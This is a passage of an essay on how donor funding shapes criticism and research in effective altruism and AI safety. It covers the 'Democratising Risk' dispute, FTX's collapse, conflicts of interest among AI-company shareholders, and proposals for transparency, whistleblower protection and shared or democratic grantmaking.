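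Cremer and Kemp said that some reviewers of "Democratising Risk" told them the field already welcomed criticism, then tried to prevent the paper's publication, mainly for fear of offending funders who shared the outlook it criticised. Senior scholars privately warned them that anyone who criticised the central figures of effective altruism might be unable to get money from its donors, such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether these warnings were correct. Other people thanked them privately but asked not to be named, and the two considered publishing anonymously. They also said that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

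Grantmakers replied within the first few comments. One, Will, said he was sorry to hear of the authors' experience and would be excited to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism or longtermism. Another, Nick, wrote that the criticisms "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his funding decisions. Both spoke only for themselves. A third commenter said that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and thought discouraging such work would do more harm than publishing it. The head of EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, said it was also interested in funding critiques.

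These statements can all be true. The senior scholars could have been afraid of a punishment that no grantmaker intended. The fear would still do damage if it led researchers to drop their criticisms. The funder, having never seen those criticisms, could then truthfully say that it had never punished anyone.

Neither account measures how much criticism goes unpublished. Cremer and Kemp describe one paper, which was published. Some reviewers may have resisted it because they thought it was badly argued, as the forum commenter Rubi did. Rubi also asked what "tried to prevent" meant, and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. The grantmakers made public promises about decisions they would later make in private. Even a sincere grantmaker can judge a critic's next proposal slightly too harshly. Rejected applicants often don't learn the real reason for the decision, and sometimes the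 funder doesn't know it either.

Researchers have methods for measuring this kind of self-censorship. They could show half of a group four harmless statements and ask each person only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth: "I have left a criticism out of my work because a funder might dislike it." If the first half answered 1.8 on average and the second 2.1, the difference would imply that about 30 per cent of the group had censored themselves, without anyone having to admit it individually. But the field is small, and with 200 respondents the margin of error could easily approach 30 percentage points, as large as the effect.

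Testing for retaliation requires a different experiment. Evaluators could score identical proposals attributed to different applicants, some with a record of criticising the funder and others with an equally strong record on neutral subjects. A lower average score for the critics would show bias, whatever assurances the funder gave. If the scores were the same, the remaining problem would be researchers' fear of retaliation, which funders could reduce by publishing the result.

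The forum debate also addressed what a funder owes its critics. Rubi thought that punishing criticism of a field's dominant ideas was a sign of terrible thinking, but that it was perfectly fine to stop funding poor criticism. Rubi also thought funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of arguments that would do harm if believed. Several commenters objected strongly, and one, Guy, thought funding should never depend on agreement with the funder. Someone replied that an animal rights foundation may surely prefer applicants who care about animals.

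Guy replied that a funder has to keep judging, grant after grant, whether an applicant still shares its starting assumption, and may end up judging whether the applicant agrees with its conclusions. For instance, a foundation might begin by asking that researchers care about animals, and come to favour those who would rather improve cages than abolish farming. In existential risk research, "cares about human survival" could similarly turn into "thinks AI is the main threat" without anyone deciding on the change. Funders can't support everybody, because money is limited and some work is bad, but this risk is a reason to have several funders with different opinions, so that an argument one donor considers bad can still reach another.

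### Which institutions survive

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed the field the risk of depending on one donor. FTX, run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched a charitable Future Fund that February with plans to give away at least $100 million within the year. That November, the fund's staff resigned and organisations lost grants they had already budgeted for. Some that had received money faced demands to return it. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

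The collapse of FTX is better evidence that research organisations are financially vulnerable than that donors influence their ideas, because FTX did not withdraw the money out of dislike for anyone's research. But it does provide something like a natural experiment, since organisations lost grants for reasons unrelated to their work. Researchers could compare these organisations with similar groups that had other donors, and see how many closed or changed subject. If many of the FTX grantees moved towards the priorities of the remaining donors, that would suggest that funding influences research. A careful study would also have to allow for donors who left because the scandal damaged the movement's reputation.

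Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money. This helped them but also made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the head of an animal welfare charity says that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They may not have been able to act on that lesson in AI safety, where Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) still provides almost three quarters of the philanthropic money in the 2026 digest.

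By contrast, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. According to the institute's closing statement, it had faced growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The faculty may have seen the matter differently, but the fundraising freeze suggests that the institute could still find donors. On this account, a university closed the field's best-known institute even though rich people had been willing to support it.

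Donors continued to support related work at Oxford. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant of $5.4 million to the university's AI Governance Initiative in early 2025. The money now pays for research closer to current policy than much of what Bostrom's institute did. Researchers who want to stay at a university need the goodwill of both its administrators and a donor. A donor may like speculative work on the far future that a philosophy faculty finds embarrassing, and the faculty may protect a critic whom the donor would rather not fund.

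### Donors with shares in AI companies

Much of the new money comes from the AI industry. All seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each was worth about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL put the founders' pledge at $112 billion, fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report from the week after the sale, notes that the share price had fallen below the offer price and that the pledges are voluntary and can be withdrawn.

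About half of Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares under a scheme in which the company matches their gifts, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The company's own fund will hold a further 5 per cent of its shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic will wholly own the fund and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political donations. The company had not yet said how it would govern the fund. The fund and the pledges by founders and employees would together direct about a fifth of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. Nobody knows how much of this will reach existential risk research, since many of these donors also care about global health and animals.

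Older donors also have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (later Macroscopic) also invested. The organisations backed by these four investors gave about $475 million of the digest's $550 million total for 2025. KSL reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The other investors may have sold some of their stakes.

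Such ties create a conflict of interest even if everyone is honest. Suppose a non-profit discovers a serious danger in Anthropic's newest model, and the news cuts the share price by 10 per cent. The founders would lose about $3 billion of the wealth they mean to keep, and their pledge would shrink by about $11 billion, more than Coefficient has directed in its whole history. A pledge to charity thus weakens the donors' own incentive to protect the share price, but gives that incentive to every organisation that hopes for their money, including those whose job is to report such dangers.

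Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* examined how some of these organisations protect themselves. Transformer, which covers AI policy, discloses that it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. METR, which tests advanced models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on donations from company employees.

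Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, has acknowledged that employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might do the reviewing. A non-profit with no shares in Anthropic could therefore still expect its future funding to come from Anthropic shareholders.

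The worry is that such donors will favour safety work that suits the company. Testing models and researching alignment make a company look responsible and let it continue, whereas a successful campaign to stop development would cost its shareholders a lot of money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. But as a rejected applicant she is not a neutral witness, and a funder could have turned the group down for many other reasons. Tallinn's record also counts against a simple version of the theory. The digest lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among his priorities, and his fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder wants to halt AI research altogether. Although he made almost $1.4 million of it conditional on donations from other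 people, it was still a large commitment to an organisation whose goals conflict with his financial interests.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that donations from Anthropic's employees could reshape the field without anyone intending it. "Moloch" is the movement's nickname for a bad outcome that nobody wants but competition produces anyway. The employees share friends, sources of information, financial advisers and an interest in the company's success, so they could favor similar groups when they donate, even if they disagree about much else. Groups whose plans appeal to them would grow, and the rest would shrink or adapt. The essay concedes that some employees are critical of Anthropic, that drug company employees donate to critics of their industry, and that government funding is growing.

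Money from outside the companies could offset some of this. In October 2025 ten American foundations, led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme covering democracy, education, work, culture and security. Its average of $100 million a year is about a quarter of Coefficient's 2025 AI safety funding, as reported in the digest. Most of the money will probably go to present-day problems.

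The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify because it is a non-profit with broad aims, but its wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. It lists "AI resilience" as one of its first three priorities, and an OpenAI co-founder runs that programme. The digest expects $250 million from the foundation in 2026, a guess based on its plan to spend $1 billion on all its causes. Some of its other giving is unrelated to existential risk. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American non-profits that provide local services, arts and journalism. The recipients may use any AI product or none, so the foundation has at least avoided the most direct way of using charity to increase OpenAI's sales.

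Researchers have an unusually good chance to study how donations from Anthropic employees affect research and criticism, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Researchers could record now which organisations favour halting AI, which favour testing it, and what each has published about Anthropic. After a few years, they could compare the employees' grants with those of donors who own no AI shares, and check whether organisations that received the employees' money had become less critical of the company than similar organisations that had not.

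## Who should control grants and institutions

Studies like these could show how donors' money affects research, but the donors would still decide who gets it. Cremer wanted to change that. After several grantmakers promised to fund criticism of effective altruism (EA), she wrote a draft called *EA Structural Reforms*, which Kemp commented on, and circulated it among funders. She felt fairly sure about some of the reforms and wanted somebody to start implementing them, but she thought others needed more study. In February 2022 she put a list of measures to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and spent an hour in his office arguing for them.

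FTX collapsed that November. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, an article for the news site Vox, Cremer (2023) blamed the movement's ties to Bankman-Fried on its reliance on individuals with good intentions, not on longtermism or utilitarianism. People will sometimes trust the wrong person, so she wanted institutions in which they could "be wrong safely". She wrote that she had failed to get any of her suggestions implemented.

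In January 2023, about ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published *Doing EA Better*. It runs to more than 20,000 words, borrows many of Cremer's ideas and sets deadlines for some of them. Its proposals and Cremer's cover five kinds of reform.

| Reform | Cremer's draft | *Doing EA Better* |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | List all funding sources; report conflicts of interest in grants | List sources within six months; begin independent audits within a year |
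| Whistleblowers | Legal, financial and social support | The same, within six months |
| Funding for critics | A "counter foundation" with a guaranteed minimum budget (tentative) | Hire people with unorthodox views |
| Diversity of donors | Halve reliance on effective altruist money within five years | The same for tech billionaires' money too; split up the big funders within three years |
| Collective control | Collective grant decisions within five years, after small trials | The same, plus elected leaders, and democratic institutions within three years |

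Someone who thinks electing grantmakers is a terrible idea may still want to know who funds a research institute. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows?* takes roughly this position. It treats whistleblower protection as obviously worth having and democratic funding as more complicated.

### Transparency, whistleblowers and critics

Cremer's article gives an example of what secrecy can hide. In 2019 someone leaked her a draft document from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's coordinating body, on how to score people who attended its conferences. A person's IQ earned points only if it was above 120. People who worked on poverty or climate change scored low, while those who worked on AI or for the movement's own organisations scored highest. The person who started the draft told Cremer that the centre had dropped the idea, and agreed that the community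 should be told about it, but she says it never was.

Conflicts of interest are a more routine problem. *Doing EA Better* reports that one of the movement's funds disclosed in 2019 that it had made several grants to its grantmakers' friends and housemates, and that the fund then appears to have stopped publishing this information. Readers could object only because of the disclosures. Disclosure also leaves the conflicted person in charge, so a contributor to *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list* proposed that reviewers stand aside when a housemate applies, which would have few drawbacks. *Doing EA Better* goes much further and suggests a gap of about five years before a grant recipient can work for a funder. In a field this small, that could exclude many of the people who understand the proposals.

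Transparency would probably not have exposed FTX. A list of donors would have included the company's name, which was already public, but not the shortfall in its accounts. Professional investors with far more at stake also missed the fraud, although some of the movement's leaders had known Bankman-Fried for years and had better opportunities to notice warning signs. Cremer herself points out that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had thorough reporting of conflicts of interest but evaded it.

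Whistleblower protection addresses that weakness, because an employee may know what the accounts conceal. It is hard to argue against in principle. But in a six-person institute, colleagues would work out who had complained almost at once, so the scheme would need somebody independent to run it and money to support people who lose their jobs. It would also do little for a researcher who has no misconduct to report but thinks the field's priorities are wrong.

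Cremer's counter foundation would pay for critical research and investigative journalism, and its minimum budget would rise with the movement's other grants. At 0.5 per cent, for example, Coefficient Giving's estimated $400 million for AI safety in 2025 would have provided $2 million for critics. A fixed formula would stop the donor from cutting the budget after an embarrassing report. Someone would still have to choose the critics, and a body created to criticise would have a reason to find fault even where there was none. Newspapers and auditors ordinarily face these problems too, and the problems seem manageable at this cost.

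### Dependence on one donor

Halving an organisation's reliance on effective altruist money is much harder. Suppose an institute gets $800,000 from effective altruist donors and $200,000 from everyone else. If "reliance" means those donors' share of its budget, the institute must cut that share from 80 per cent to 40. It could replace $400,000 of their money with money from outside. If it found no new outside donors, it would have to shrink its budget to about $333,000, so that the existing $200,000 made up 60 per cent. Cremer proposes the target because an institute would have to convince people outside the movement that its work is good. But a subject can be both important and unfashionable, and the target would then penalise an institute because other people neglect its subject.

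In 2023, MacAskill described in unusual detail how centralised the effective altruism movement was. He estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 per cent of the money for "movement-building", which means recruiting, training and organising effective altruists. This is different from funding for research on existential risk. Anyone planning a movement-building project that cost $1 million a year or more probably needed Open Philanthropy's support. Effective Ventures housed most of this work. All 17 people MacAskill named as examples of the movement's senior figures, including himself, had worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at Effective Ventures.

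He nevertheless described the movement as only partly centralised. Nobody owns the name "effective altruism", anyone can start a project, and its organisations make their own plans. He thought the movement had the drawbacks of both systems, since outsiders held it responsible as a single body but nobody inside had the authority to run it. He saw some advantages in central control, especially for dealing with people who behave badly, and thought it would be easier to decentralise later than to centralise. He still leaned towards decentralising, mainly because he doubted that anyone could impose central control. He also thought that competition improves organisations and that a movement with a few dominant thinkers may get stuck with their mistakes. He wanted more large donors, more regranting (giving other people budgets from which they make grants on their own judgement) and independence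 for some of Effective Ventures' projects. He also planned to leave its British board.

One reader replied that MacAskill's own facts showed a highly centralised movement, because legal independence means little when one organisation has most of the money. Another answered that Open Philanthropy did not use its money to dictate other organisations' decisions. Both can be right, because a director may plan every project around what she thinks a funder wants even if the funder never issues an order.

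### The unilateralist's curse

More funders would bring more points of view. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* argues that a small group of grantmakers has to rely on shortcuts, such as whether an acquaintance can vouch for the applicant or whether she went to a famous university, and so keeps missing the same talented people. Funders who judge applicants differently could find some of those people. Similarly, two antivirus programs that each catch 90 per cent of viruses will together catch 99 per cent if their errors are independent, but still only 90 per cent if they miss the same viruses.

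Having more funders also makes it easier for harmful projects to get money, because a project that one funder rightly rejects can go to others until one approves it by mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when several well-meaning people can each act alone and the most optimistic of them decides for everybody.

Suppose that funders judge independently, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a given harmful project for a good one and a 30 per cent chance of recognising the merit of a good but unusual one. The last row adds a shared screening team that blocks 80 per cent of harmful projects and 5 per cent of good ones before any funder sees them.

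| Who must approve | Harmful project gets money | Unusual good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of five funders | 41% | 83% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 16% |
| Any one of five, after screening | 8% | 79% |

If harmful and good proposals are equally common, five independent funders do better than one unless the harm from a bad project is more than about 1.7 times the benefit from a good one. A careless experiment with a pathogen could exceed that ratio many times over, but a bad philosophy paper won't come close. The case for independent funders therefore depends heavily on the subject, and commenters on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* suggested trying new methods in areas with fewer hazards.

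MacAskill described a norm under which people consult widely and go ahead with a project only if the median estimate of its value is positive. With five judges, this is the majority rule in the table. It blocks nearly all harmful projects and also most that are good but unusual. *Democratising Risk* is an awkward case for this norm because some of its reviewers thought publishing it would do harm.

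Screening looks best in the table, but only because the example assumes a very good screening team that judges only whether projects are dangerous. If the team began to reject proposals for being unorthodox, it would recreate the central control that the extra funders were supposed to end. One commenter suggested a milder safeguard, which is that a grantmaker who thinks a project is dangerous should tell the applicant so plainly and offer a conversation with an expert. An applicant who gets only a polite refusal may try another funder.

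### Whose money it is

Collective control attracted the fiercest objections. The simplest is that the money belongs to the donors. Moskovitz and Tuna may take advice from effective altruists without owing them a vote, just as a person who asks friends where to give doesn't owe them control of her money. The movement's organisations could try to force a change by jointly refusing Open Philanthropy's grants until it gave up control, but their staff would be risking their livelihoods, and new donors would probably stay away.

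One participant in the forum debate thought that this ignored an implicit bargain. Many people had turned down well-paid careers to do research or run organisations, trusting others to earn money and fund the work. If there was such a bargain, the people who did the work have some claim on the funds. Others answered that nobody had made such a deal, and that Moskovitz became rich without the movement's help. Even if the bargain is real, it does not support democracy, because its proponent wanted influence to depend on each person's past contribution, which would give a few people far more say than the rest.

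The owner of the money may legally decide how to spend it, but political theorists ask when spending it becomes a form of public power. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy lets rich people shape public life without answering to voters or customers, and that taxpayers subsidise it. An American who deducts a $1 million gift at a tax rate of 35 per cent pays $350,000 less in tax. This weakens the donor's claim that the money is nobody else's business. But the Treasury would otherwise have received that $350,000, so the subsidy supports a claim by the public and gives effective altruists no special right to vote.

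Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they can serve democracy by supporting a variety of views about the public good, and by paying for slow, risky experiments that companies and elected governments avoid. If an experiment succeeds, the public can decide whether to adopt it. Much existential risk research fits the second justification well. A donor who pays for work on food supplies after a nuclear war is exploring a neglected problem, and governments remain free to ignore the findings. The first justification is harder to apply to a field in which one organisation provides most of the philanthropic money.

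Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), is more concerned with the relationships that giving creates. A gift can help its recipients and still leave them subordinate to the donor, and generous donors can take over decisions that citizens should make together. On this view, the good intentions of Open Philanthropy's staff do not remove the problem, because an institute is still subject to their power even if they treat it well. Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, warned similarly that the movement could become a "playground for wealthy donors".

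Her argument suggests a remedy that requires no election. A ten-year grant with few conditions gives a donor much less power than ten annual grants of the same total value, because the recipient doesn't have to please the donor every year. *Doing EA Better* proposes that funders consider paying for permanent posts such as professorships, which would reduce donors' power further. The drawback is that donors could not easily withdraw from work that turned out badly.

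### Who would vote

A donor who agreed to share control would have to decide with whom. Effective altruism has no general membership list. The electorate could be everyone who has pledged a tenth of their income, everyone who works for one of its organisations, or everyone with a forum account, and each group would probably choose different grants. A loose definition would also tempt applicants to recruit friends as voters.

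Norway's effective altruists run their organisation democratically. Members pay a yearly fee, and an annual assembly elects the board, which sets the strategy. But in the years that a member described, the fees covered little more than the cost of the assembly, and most of the organisation's funding came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose money the members did not control.

Another objection is that voters have little reason to study the options. Suppose 5,001 people vote between two grants, one of which would do $2 million more good. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, a single voter has about a 1.1 per cent chance of deciding the result. A selfish voter would not bother to read the applications. An altruist should count the benefit to everybody, which makes an informed vote worth over $20,000 in expectation and easily justifies an evening's reading. But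 if each of the others has a 55 per cent chance of voting for the same option, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls to practically zero, and so does the altruist's incentive to read.

People have more reason to inform themselves when they vote on a small panel. On a panel of 51, one vote has about an 11 per cent chance of being decisive if each of the other members is equally likely to vote either way, and about 9 per cent if each is 55 per cent likely to favour the same side. The organisers can also pay the members for their time. Cremer's draft is closer to this than to a mass vote. She proposed small trials in a safe area, with experts always involved and randomly chosen effective altruists reviewing an existing committee's decisions. Every method would include public deliberation before the vote. The objection about uninformed voters has little force against her trials, but it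 remains a serious problem for the referendums that *Doing EA Better* suggests for the biggest decisions.

A panel of effective altruists would not represent humanity. *Doing EA Better* describes the typical member as a fairly young white man from a well-off Western family who studied philosophy, economics or a technical subject at an elite university. If that is accurate, moving power from a dozen grantmakers to a sample of members would replace a small unrepresentative group with a larger one. The larger group might catch favouritism and some blind spots, but a minority would still be making decisions for everyone, which is the complaint in *Democratising Risk*.

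One forum commenter asked why the voters had to be effective altruists, and suggested consulting the people who stand to gain most from a grant. This works fairly well for malaria, because researchers can ask villagers what they need. It is harder for existential risk, which affects everyone alive and anyone born later. A donor could still start by deciding whom to consult based on what each grant funds. A philosophy paper needs no public vote, but an outdoor test of sunlight-reflecting particles could affect farmers downwind, who have a much better claim to be consulted than effective altruists living elsewhere. For a campaign to change national law, a panel of randomly chosen citizens of that country would make more sense than a panel of effective altruists.

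Some of the reforms also conflict. A forum critic noted that *Doing EA Better* recommends that organisations hire more people from outside effective altruism and let their staff run them. An organisation that did both might soon stop pursuing the aims its donors had funded. Defenders of the proposals could reply that this would be no loss if the new aims were better, but donors would be unlikely to agree to that in advance.

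*A libertarian socialist's view on how EA can improve* takes a middle position. It places the movement's funding decisions at the technocratic extreme of a scale from rule by experts to populism, but warns against putting every decision to a referendum or a citizens' assembly. A middle position seems right for grants, because the arguments against a mass vote by members, though strong, don't justify leaving a few professionals unchecked.

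### Experiments with shared grantmaking

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund already divides the work of judging applications between its evaluators and donor. They estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and the fund derives its grants from those estimates. Suppose an evaluator scores the first $100,000 for a food-security group at 10, the next $100,000 for that group at 4, and the first $100,000 for an AI group at 6. With $200,000 to divide, she would give $100,000 to each group, although she rates the food group higher.

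In 2025 an organisation's total was the sum of the recommendations from the fund's main, freedom and fairness panels and from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which, as its name suggests, is an artificial evaluator based on an average. An applicant could therefore get money by appealing to only one panel. This makes it easier for unusual projects to succeed, but also exposes the fund somewhat more to the unilateralist's curse than a majority vote would.

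The Survival and Flourishing Fund's separate freedom panel recommended $3.29 million in grants in 2024, more than the $1 million to $3 million the fund had expected (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*). The panel exceeded its range again in 2025, by a much larger margin. For 2026, the fund planned to give away $10 million to $20 million through a main panel of six evaluators. The evaluators help Tallinn judge grants, but he keeps the final say, so the process makes him better informed without making him accountable to anyone.

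The Survival and Flourishing Fund also began offering "matching pledges" in 2025, under which a wealthy funder promises to add to other people's donations. If the rate is one to one, a teacher who gives $500 to a research group also directs $500 of the funder's money. She can direct that money only to organisations the funder has already picked.

Regranting spreads funding decisions among more people. FTX's Future Fund gave outsiders their own grantmaking budgets, and the non-profit Manifund began a programme in 2023 that planned to distribute about $2 million. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* welcomed the Future Fund's scheme but worried that the fund would choose regranters who shared its biases. Choosing like-minded regranters could add many grantmakers without adding much diversity of opinion.

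A fund can pool money from many donors without letting them choose the grants. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690, but its professional staff decide where the money goes. The Effective Altruism Forum's donation elections, which began in 2023, let users vote on how to divide a pot among charities, but the pot is only tens of thousands of dollars.

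"Quadratic funding", which *Issues with centralised grantmaking* also suggests, tries to reward breadth of support. In its basic form, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations it receives. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets

(100 × √1)<sup>2</sup> = $10,000,

of which $9,900 comes from a central fund. If one person gives $100, the project gets (√100)<sup>2</sup> = $100, with nothing added. The method gives small donors a great deal of influence, but someone who opens 100 false accounts can collect the same $9,900, so it too depends on knowing who belongs to the electorate.

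These schemes show that donors can share decisions without chaos, but nobody has compared the results with what ordinary grantmakers would have achieved, so we don't know whether shared decisions are better. *Doing EA Better* proposes removing the worst applications and awarding some of the money by lottery, which could make such a comparison possible. Suppose that 100 applications pass the first check. Grantmakers choose 20, and a draw picks 20 of the remaining 80. Three years later, assessors who don't know how each project got its money judge what it achieved. If the two groups did equally well, the grantmakers' choices would have added little, and there would be less reason to defer to them. A panel of members could also choose a third group, to be assessed in the same way.

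### What had changed by 2026

*Doing EA Better* set deadlines for splitting up the large funders and making institutions democratic, which passed in January 2026. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, had not split up. Its donors and staff still decide on its grants, and collective control is still limited to small funds and a few national associations.

The decentralisation MacAskill wanted has gone further than he expected. He thought about half of Effective Ventures' projects would become independent, but Effective Ventures later decided to separate from all of them. New donors from AI companies also reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, but they do not make anyone more accountable.

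Progress on the easier reforms is uneven. Large funders publish many of their grants, and some grantmakers and journalists disclose personal or financial ties, but they set their own rules for doing so. Individual organisations may protect whistleblowers, but there is no sign of the common scheme or the counter foundation that Cremer proposed. These reforms would have cost little and left donors in control of their money, so the objections to collective control cannot explain why they stalled.

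*Moving toward more concrete proposals for reform* gives one likely reason for the inaction, that the proposals were too vague, and suggests raising a modest sum to develop them. MacAskill's account gives another reason, that nobody is in charge of the whole movement, so a demand that "EA" should do something is addressed to nobody in particular. That excuse is weaker for the largest funder, which could have paid for a whistleblower scheme or a counter foundation without anyone else's permission.
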